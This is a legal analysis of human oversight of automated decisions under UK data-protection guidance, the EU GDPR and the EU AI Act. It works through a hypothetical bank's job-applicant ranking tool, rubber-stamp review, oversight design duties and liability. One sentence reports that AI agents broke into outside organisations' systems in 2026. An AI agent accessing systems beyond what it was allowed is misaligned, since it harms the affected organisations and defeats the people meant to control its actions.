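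The Act does not define "meaningful". The ICO proposed criteria in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Its consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), but the guidance is still a draft. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter that contains the criteria, a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

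- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the person should apply it to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did.

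The person must also act before the organisation applies the decision and while it can still be changed. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a human look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. Those decisions are solely automated, as are decisions in which a person only enters the data or only designed the system. The bank's head of recruitment, who chooses the selection criteria and reviews the figures each quarter, is therefore not meaningfully involved in any single rejection.

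The training criterion goes further than the Working Party's reference to competence. A recruiter who does not know what the tool gets wrong would not meet it, even after reading every file.

Under the draft, the ICO does not regard software as taking a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. By the same reasoning, a bank that automatically rejects everyone who lacks a certain qualification might say that its managers took that decision when they wrote the rule. The safeguards would then not protect applicants, even though nobody had looked at them individually.

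### Two recruiters

Suppose the bank's tool recommends rejecting 200 applicants. One recruiter confirms all the rejections in an hour, an average of 18 seconds per applicant. Another, who can change the result, spends ten minutes reading each file and takes more than 33 hours.

| What the ICO looks for | 200 confirmations in an hour | Reading the files |
|---|---|---|
| A review that can affect the outcome | The emails have not gone out, but there is no time to reconsider anyone | The emails wait until the recruiter has finished |
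| Influence | The recruiter never changes a result | The recruiter moves some applicants to the interview list |
| Discretion and authority | The screen has an override button, but a manager queries each use | The recruiter can set the ranking aside without permission |
| Training | The recruiter knows how to operate the screen | The recruiter knows that the tool undervalues foreign qualifications |
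| Attention to the relevant data | The recruiter sees a name and a score | The recruiter reads the application and the reasons for the score |

The first recruiter fails the UK test and almost certainly the EU one. In the EU, the bank has broken Article 22 unless it can rely on an exception, which is harder to do because a large employer can manage 33 hours of work. In the UK, the bank may reject people this way, but it has to treat the decisions as automated. If it tells applicants that a recruiter assessed them and gives them no way to challenge the result, it fails to provide the required safeguards.

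The second recruiter passes the UK test. The Working Party's criteria lead to the same conclusion in the EU, though SCHUFA leaves some doubt if the final results nearly always match the ranking. The bank would have a stronger case if its records showed what the recruiter examined and why some results changed.

Many employers fall between these two. A recruiter might read the 20 highest-ranked applications with care and reject the other 180 together without opening them. The recruiter has a meaningful part in only the first 20 decisions, so under the ICO's draft the bank must provide the safeguards to the other 180 applicants. Neither the EU nor the UK test sets a minimum review time. A recruiter may need only a few seconds to see that an applicant lacks a licence the job requires, but much longer to judge a career that does not fit the tool's categories.

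This is separate from whether the bank complies with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight even if a person takes the final decision.

### What organisations do in practice

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers that automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Some did not realise they were doing so, and so did not see that they owed applicants the safeguards. Their mistake would be hard to spot from outside, because an applicant who gets an ordinary rejection letter has no reason to ask for a human review.

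SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the employers took part voluntarily. They are therefore not a representative sample, and we cannot use the finding to estimate what share of British employers has this problem. Firms that agree to discuss their hiring with a regulator may be more careful than the rest. The ICO also used the word "likely" and was not ruling on individual rejections. But its draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

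The ICO now expects employers to test their tools for bias regularly, with monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. It also expects them to tell jobseekers how they use automation and how to challenge a decision or request a human review. Bias reviews could reveal a fault that affects a whole group of applicants, which a recruiter who sees one file at a time would probably miss, but they do not make an automated rejection a human decision.

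A similar problem arises in French law, which distinguishes between fully and partly automated administrative decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel's conditions for relying on an algorithm alone apply only to fully automated decisions, so an authority can avoid them by describing a decision as partly automated. In November 2024 the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman, reported that humans sometimes play no part in decisions described this way. For a decision to count as partly automated, officials must take positive, concrete and significant action during the decision process. The ombudsman also warned that officials who do take part may approve the system's results without questioning them.

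## What must the EU AI Act's high-risk systems allow an overseer to do?

Article 14, the EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight, covers how companies design high-risk systems, not how a person makes a particular decision. If a bank buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the company selling it must design it so that a recruiter can understand the ranking, set it aside and stop the tool. Article 26 separately requires the bank to assign oversight to someone competent.

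An AI system can be high-risk under the Act either because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

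### Design, purpose and division of labour

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to have a design, including suitable interface tools, that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. A tool that showed a recruiter only a ranked list of job applicants' names would probably fail, because the recruiter could not tell why anyone was near the bottom.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For job applicants, the main risk is discrimination. The seller must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. If it built the tool to rank applicants for junior posts, for instance, it should expect that a busy recruiter may also use it for management posts. Oversight matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Those requirements still apply,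 so the seller cannot skip testing for bias and rely on a recruiter to catch the mistakes.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The seller can build them into the tool where technically feasible, identify measures for the bank to carry out, or both. For example, the seller might build in a display of the reasons for each score, and specify in the instructions how many files one recruiter should handle in a day. Paragraph 1 still requires the seller to design the tool for oversight, even if paragraph 3 read alone might let it leave every measure to the bank.

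*Recital 73*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, describes some of these measures. The preamble explains the law but creates no duties. Where appropriate, a system should have operational constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The ranking tool could do this by flagging an application from a country whose qualifications it has rarely processed.

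### Five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not prescribe particular features, so the examples in this table are only illustrations.

| The overseer must be able to | The ranking tool could | A design that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | State that it scores foreign qualifications unreliably, and show when one group's scores suddenly drop | A brochure that gives only an overall accuracy figure |
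| Remain aware of automation bias | Remind recruiters of the risk after they have accepted 50 recommendations in a row | One sentence in a long manual |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explain what a score of 70 measures and what lowered it | A bare number or a red light |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Let the recruiter open any file and move any applicant to the interview list | An override that works only for the top 20 applicants |
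| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the ranking and hold every unsent rejection | A stop button that leaves queued emails to go out |

Overriding and stopping deal with different faults. If the tool misjudges one candidate's career break, the recruiter can override that result. If it gives every graduate of one university a score of zero, the recruiter needs to stop it, because correcting a single result would leave the other graduates at the bottom of the ranking. The Act does not define a "safe state" for software that ranks people. The sensible reading is a state in which nobody receives a rejection that the fault may have caused.

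The override is also of little use without the first three abilities, because a recruiter who doesn't know the tool's weak spots has no basis for deciding when to use it. This part of Article 14 resembles the Slovak Constitutional Court's demand that officials know the blind spots of the particular system they use, but it requires the seller, who usually knows the most about those blind spots, to act first.

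Paragraph 4 does not guarantee that anyone uses these abilities, because the bank decides how much time its recruiter has for each file.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing data such as facial images with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to Recital 73, the extra check is needed because a wrong match can have serious consequences.

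In Baum and Laux's terms, the two people are in the loop, since the deployer cannot act on the match without them. The rest of Article 14 has no such requirement. The ranking tool does not identify anyone biometrically, so Article 14 does not require even one recruiter to approve each rejection, let alone two.

Two checks help most when they are independent. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm only 4% of false matches when their errors are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% when the second checker follows the first. The word "separately" supports independent checks, but Recital 73 says the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record each verification. The checkers may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be operating the system. Even checkers who never speak to each other may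 both defer to the same software.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police may therefore not need two people to confirm a match before arresting a suspected thief, even though a shop might need that confirmation to turn the same person away.

### Why "effective" and not "meaningful"?

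Article 14 does not define "effectively", but the word suits the Act's structure. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the Act as a mix of product-safety law and fundamental-rights protection. Product-safety law judges products against a level of acceptable risk, so the natural test for an oversight feature is whether it reduces risk. Data-protection law, by contrast, uses "meaningful" to describe a person's part in a decision.

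Article 22 of the GDPR therefore concerns whether this applicant's rejection was solely automated, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the tool allows people to oversee it effectively. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring someone who can correct the process from outside, whereas they note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop.

Either requirement can be met without the other:

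- The tool has all the features in the table, but the recruiter confirms 200 rejections in an hour. The seller may have complied with Article 14, while the bank's decisions are solely automated under the GDPR.
- The recruiter reads each file for ten minutes and often departs from the ranking, but the tool does not explain its scores and has no way to stop a faulty run. The decisions count as human under the GDPR, while the seller has probably breached Article 14.

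Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision may still be automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the seller and the bank both meet their oversight duties and the recruiter knows about automation bias. They rely on SCHUFA, the credit-scoring case, in which the Court of Justice looked at how strongly the final decision drew on the score. In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data-protection authorities were more hopeful and suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22. These views are compatible, because good oversight can stop a decision from counting as automated, but a bank cannot prove that it did so by pointing to the tool's features.

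### A duty to make people aware of their own bias

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the requirement about automation bias in Article 14(4)(b) is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had earlier referred to experiments in which people trusted a system beyond its intended supporting role, and had called for safe design and proper training to overcome this. The final recital does not include this explanation.

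The law also places the duty on a company that controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The seller designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank has much more influence over tiredness, workload, training and whether people must answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the bank's own duty to assign competent and supported overseers should include making them aware of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

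Suppose an applicant or a regulator claims that the seller has breached the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier identify several problems of proof.

Awareness is an inner state, which courts can establish, as they do with intent in criminal trials. But a seller could argue that the law only requires sellers to *enable* awareness, and that a warning on the screen is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that nobody takes in has no effect. Their reading gives the duty some force, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, because someone must show how the warning affected the recruiter's thinking.

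It is hard to tell from a single decision whether automation bias influenced an overseer. A recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation may have deferred to the tool, or may have examined the file and made the same mistake. Researchers usually detect automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and re-creating a bank's working conditions for a lawsuit would probably cost too much. Standardised tests for automation bias might become available, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

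There may also be no agreed correct result. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A seller states that its tool should select each group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the seller's target, but one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the result may be deferring to the tool, or may reasonably think that 20 applicants are too few to show unfairness. The overseer must also consider EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context than the seller's rule. If nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided, it is hard to prove that bias changed the decision.

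The remaining option is expert evidence about the conditions of the work. A psychologist could examine the information the tool gave the recruiter about automation bias and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Two hundred confirmations in an hour would be strong evidence of a poor review, although they would not show that any particular applicant deserved an interview. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend heavily on such experts, and the Court of Justice generally relies on the evidence the parties submit.

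These difficulties are most serious for someone trying to prove bias after a bad decision. A regulator could instead check beforehand whether the seller had tested the tool's reminders on people doing realistic work. Laux and Ruschemeier mention such testing as a possible gold standard, though they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a danger in people trusting AI too little. Article 14 names over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. To guard against over-reliance, the seller of a hiring tool might design it so that recruiters reject its advice too readily. A recruiter could then follow personal preference and deny an interview to an applicant whom the tool had rightly placed near the top. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted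 this risk because they regarded human error as a consequence of having people make the decisions.

### A human in the process does not take a tool out of the high-risk class

All these duties apply only if the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so a tool that ranks applicants does not stop being high-risk just because a recruiter always makes the final decision. If it did, a seller could escape the duty to enable human oversight by promising that a human would be involved.

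One of the draft's examples describes a tool that closely matches the bank's. The tool in the example scores and ranks applications by comparing them with job descriptions or past hiring data, and recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The European Commission classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, software for background checks is high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances in practice, even though human review is formally part of the process.

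Human involvement can matter indirectly. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider may exempt an Annex III system that is meant only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment.

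The draft interprets these exemptions narrowly. Software that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories may qualify. Software that scores or ranks applicants does more than a narrow procedural task, and software that makes a specific recommendation does more than a preparatory one. The ranking tool would also not qualify because it profiles applicants, and the exemptions never cover profiling.

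Under the draft, a seller also could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the tool into a document reader, a scoring module and a sorting module, because the European Commission would assess them together. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help either if the seller's marketing promotes that use.

Laux and Ruschemeier had criticised the exemptions in 2025 because providers assess their own systems, with no advance review by an authority, and because a tool meant only to support a person may in practice decide the matter if that person over-relies on it. Article 14 then does not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. The draft keeps self-assessment but narrows this gap by excluding recommendations about individual cases from the preparatory exemption, and by requiring the "proper" review of detected patterns to be "meaningful and comprehensive".

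The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned businesses that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expected, and gave 23 July as the deadline for comments. Secure Privacy, a company that writes about compliance, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines still appear to be a draft, since the official developments listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) on 24 November do not include a final text. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which could give more detail on Article 14.

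### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the five abilities, but it delayed the requirement to provide them and allowed exceptions for some products. Article 14 now applies to Annex III uses, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, one reason was that technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

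The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines, published before the Omnibus became law, give that date as 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank could in principle keep using an old, unchanged tool without bringing it into compliance.

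For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus added Article 2(13), which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up Act. It allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, a range that includes Article 14. Two conditions apply:

- A product-safety law listed in Section A of Annex I must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement in question.
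- The limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and their effect will depend largely on how it compares the two laws. For example, a product law that requires an emergency stop but does not address automation bias might match the fifth ability in Article 14 but not the second. A careful comparison would then preserve the duty on automation bias. Article 2(13) does not apply to Annex III systems, so the Commission cannot use it to relax the rules for the bank's ranking tool.

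The Omnibus went further for machinery and moved it to its own regime, amending the EU's Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. The machinery rules will mainly determine what a factory robot must allow its overseer to do.

### Relief for banks, a longer wait for applicants

Businesses had pressed for simpler rules, and *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval as a simplification. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were glad of the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. The delay matters particularly to banks because the Act lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses. Without standards, a company would have had to build oversight features, and risk a substantial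 fine, before it knew what regulators would accept as effective. This is a good argument for more time or clearer rules, but it does not show that the duties themselves are excessive.

The delay leaves the people these systems assess without the protection of Article 14 for 16 more months. An applicant whom the bank rejects in the summer of 2027 can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, but cannot complain under the AI Act that the recruiter had no way to understand or stop the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier had already found the original Act too weak in places, because it requires awareness of automation bias rather than measures to reduce it and lets providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. In November 2026 several civil-society groups made a similar complaint about the rules for the most advanced AI. Uuk reports that their open letter asked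 the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves.

The lack of technical standards is a better reason to delay some parts of Article 14 than others. A seller hardly needs a standard to let recruiters open low-ranked files or hold back a batch of rejection emails. It is much harder to know what would count as enabling a recruiter to remain aware of automation bias.

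## Who bears the oversight duty, and who answers when it fails?

The EU AI Act divides the oversight duty between the provider, which must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer, which must assign suitable people to oversee it. An overseer who works for the deployer owes no duty under the Act, but is often the easiest person to blame when the system does harm. Anyone who wants compensation must turn to other laws, which protect an injured patient much better than a rejected job applicant.

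### What the seller and the bank each owe

Under Article 16, the company that sells the ranking tool must ensure that the tool meets the Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. The company must also put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it, and prove that the tool complies if an authority asks.

The instructions for the tool connect the seller's duties to the bank's. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that Article 13 requires the seller's instructions to describe the oversight measures, the tool's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Article 26(1) requires the bank to follow those instructions when it uses the tool. If the instructions limit a recruiter to 40 files a day, a bank that assigns 200 has clearly broken Article 26(1). Without a limit, a regulator has to rely on the vaguer duty in Article 26(2).

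That paragraph requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the only explicit oversight obligation apart from the more detailed design rules for providers. The Act does not define "support", but it should include enough time, since a competent recruiter with 18 seconds per file cannot use that competence. Article 26(3) preserves the bank's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the oversight measures, so the better reading is that the bank may choose how to staff the review, as long as someone can actually carry it out. Courts are unlikely to settle this soon, because these duties, like Article 14, apply to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027.

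Once the bank starts using the tool, Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If the bank has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the tool and inform the seller or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The bank must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully discriminates could count as a serious incident.

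Unlike a supermarket, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules in financial services law. This exception saves it from running two monitoring schemes, but those rules may have little to do with how a hiring tool treats applicants. The exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank must probably still suspend a tool it has reason to think is harmful.

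Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises. Deployers must send the results to the authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank must therefore do this assessment for software that scores borrowers, but not for software that ranks job applicants. The hiring tool may still require a data-protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

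### When a deployer becomes a provider

A bank can take on the seller's duties without writing any software. Under Article 25(1), a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

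Changing a system's intended purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. Suppose the bank subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot sold for drafting and research, and its head of recruitment sets the chatbot up to score applications. The bank has probably changed the chatbot's intended purpose. If so, it must meet Article 16 itself, including the duty to ensure that people can effectively oversee the scoring, although it knows little about how the chatbot works.

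The original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the bank targeted technical access. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank with all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needs to fulfil them.

### What the fines cover

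A seller that breaches Article 16 or a bank that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The July 2026 amendments extended these fines to breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25.

If the bank in the example has an annual turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine is €60 million. If the seller is a small company with a turnover of €4 million, its maximum is €120,000, even if its faulty tool has ranked applicants for dozens of employers. When it sets the actual fine, the authority must consider, among other things, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and what technical and organisational measures it had in place.

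Article 27, which requires a fundamental-rights assessment, is not on the list. Member states must still set penalties for every infringement of the Act, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

### The overseer as a "moral crumple zone"

The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and several other kinds of business. A recruiter employed by the bank is not an operator, so no authority can fine the recruiter under the Act for approving a bad ranking. A shop owner who runs the tool alone, however, would be both overseer and deployer, and so an operator. The Act also gives the recruiter some protection by applying the EU's whistleblowing rules to people who report infringements, such as a workload that makes oversight impossible.

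The recruiter can still lose their job or reputation. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the term to reviewers of AI decisions, describing someone placed in the chain to absorb responsibility for a failure "without the authority or the information to prevent it".

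On that description, a recruiter who is blamed after having only 18 seconds per file is in a crumple zone, but one who had ten minutes, full authority and a clear warning on the screen is not, and may deserve some of the blame.

Product design can also put someone in this position. *Don't blame me* (2026) considers an overseer who takes manual control of a drone that is about to crash. The drone's software could improve safety by blocking particularly dangerous manoeuvres. But this would weaken the causal link between the overseer's actions and a crash, and in extreme cases the overseer would become a scapegoat. The same could happen at the bank if the tool let recruiters reorder only the top 20 applicants. This might prevent some bad overrides, but a recruiter could not fairly answer for what happened to anyone ranked lower.

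### Does the law demand the impossible?

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Digest of Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, extends the criticism from employers to lawmakers. Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, argues as follows:

1. Laws such as the EU AI Act require a person to oversee a system and intervene when it fails.
2. People who passively monitor a mostly reliable system lose attention, so they are least able to react at the moment it fails.
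3. A law that demands what people cannot reliably do is in effect "mandating a breach of duty".
4. The overseer therefore becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for faults in the system's design.

Htin's main example is a 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber car misclassified a pedestrian and killed her as the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin uses the driver's distraction to illustrate how passive monitoring affects human attention.

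The case supports only part of the argument. The driver alone faced the criminal charge that Htin describes, and public discussion focused largely on the driver's distraction. But Uber settled with the family, so it did not escape civil responsibility. Putting on a television show is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, so a court could blame the driver without expecting perfect attention from anyone.

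When social workers use predictive software, people blame them for ignoring the data if they override it and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing the software's bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Htin calls this a catch-22. A recruiter who must justify every override is in a similar position.

As an account of the EU AI Act, the argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4, because the Act places the duty on the seller and the bank. If nobody could oversee the tool effectively, either the seller failed to design it properly or the bank failed to provide the necessary support. Hundreds of unthinking approvals are then evidence against those companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise treats a reviewer's approvals as proof that the oversight design failed. It adds that accountability under the GDPR stays with the organisation responsible for the data, regardless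 of who gave the approval.

That answers the legal argument better than the practical one. A manager who investigates a bad rejection will find the recruiter's name in the log, while the decision to buy the tool or cut the review team may have been made years earlier. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

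Htin would keep human oversight but proposes that courts find a deployer negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human attention. A sentencing tool, for instance, could make judges enter their own reasoning before they see its risk score. Deployers would also have to train people for the system's normal use and its failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This last proposal could recreate the original problem in another form, because a developer can complete every document in a standard and still sell a tool that nobody can oversee.

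### Who would have to compensate the applicant?

Employers and makers remain legally responsible for much of what they do with AI, whether or not a person was supposed to catch its errors, but a rejected job applicant has no single law to rely on.

| Legal route | Against whom | What the applicant might get |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act | The seller or the bank | The authority must take the complaint into account and may impose a fine, but it does not award compensation |
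| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | The bank | A clear account of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Product liability | The seller | Usually nothing |
| Data-protection law | The bank | Compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR |
| National negligence or discrimination law | The bank, perhaps the seller | Depends on the country and the facts |

#### Product liability

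The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

For physical injuries, the directive largely prevents makers from reducing their liability by blaming the overseer. Suppose diagnostic software wrongly marks a scan as clear, a doctor accepts the result and the patient's cancer spreads. If the software was defective, Article 13 bars a court from reducing the maker's liability to the patient, even if the doctor was also careless. The maker can only try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.

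The maker could still argue that the software was not defective, because it was safe as long as a doctor checked the results. A court would have to consider all the circumstances, including the instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. Article 14 of the AI Act identifies over-reliance as a risk, so a maker could hardly call it unforeseeable. A court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, and Article 14 could be such a requirement once it applies. The maker may rebut the presumption.

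Another presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal link to the damage, for example because of technical complexity, but they must still show that the defect or the link is likely. Htin omits this second condition and describes the presumption as if complexity were enough for a court to presume the causal link.

None of this helps a rejected job applicant much. The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or private data. Under its preamble, purely economic loss, a privacy infringement or discrimination does not create liability by itself. An applicant could try to claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for the loss of a job opportunity alone.

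#### Negligence

Negligence law can fill some of this gap, because the directive leaves other national liability rules in place. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which someone is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. European courts need not use this formula, but it clarifies the choice the bank made.

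Suppose a proper review of 200 rejections takes 33 hours and the bank spends one. At €40 an hour, it saves about €1,300. If the longer review would have prevented six wrongful rejections, each costing the applicant €1,000 on average, the bank is negligent under the formula because the applicants' losses of €6,000 exceed what it saved.

The formula gives a different answer when nobody could have caught the error. Htin's example is software that finds tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye. The burden of checking its results approaches infinity, so a doctor who fails to check them may not be negligent. This conflicts with Htin's claim that an impossible duty makes the overseer automatically liable. If checking is impossible, perhaps nobody is liable in negligence, unless the court considers another precaution, such as testing the software more thoroughly or not using it.

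Our applicant would also have to prove causation. Even if the bank admits that its recruiter spent 18 seconds on each file, the applicant must usually show that a careful recruiter would have decided differently.

#### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a law to make such claims easier. It would have covered the fault of providers, developers and users, and any type of damage that national law compensates, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). This could have made it more useful to a job applicant than product liability. Claimants could have relied on breaches of the AI Act, including the requirement to allow effective human oversight, according to Henderson Chambers' *New EU liability rules on AI* (2022).

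The central proposal was a presumption of causation that the defendant could rebut. According to a European Parliament summary, the claimant still had to prove fault, and the presumption covered only the link between that fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. This would have suited a claim against a seller who trained the tool badly, but less well a claim against a hurried recruiter, because the recruiter only failed to correct a ranking that the tool had produced.

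Wilson and colleagues also report that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that someone was "in the loop". If so, the bank could have argued that the presumption did not apply because a recruiter made the final decision. The proposed rules on disclosing evidence might have helped the applicant more if they had given access to records of how long each review took.

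The proposal failed because governments and parts of Parliament did not want it. Parliament's committee on the internal market considered it "premature and unnecessary" (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). An updated version from July 2024 would have increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*), but it did not win enough support. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) analyses the decision. The formal notice followed on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

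The argument resumed after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. In a parliamentary debate that October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act sets detailed rules for companies, but it does not compensate the people they harm.

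#### Contracts

For now, companies can settle some of these questions between themselves. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a firm can credibly certify real human oversight only by promising to pay if that oversight fails. Suppose the bank hires an agency that screens applicants with AI and promises a human check. Each missed error costs the bank €50,000, but the bank can prove the agency's failure only half the time. The agency would then have to promise €100,000 for each proven failure to cover the bank's average loss.

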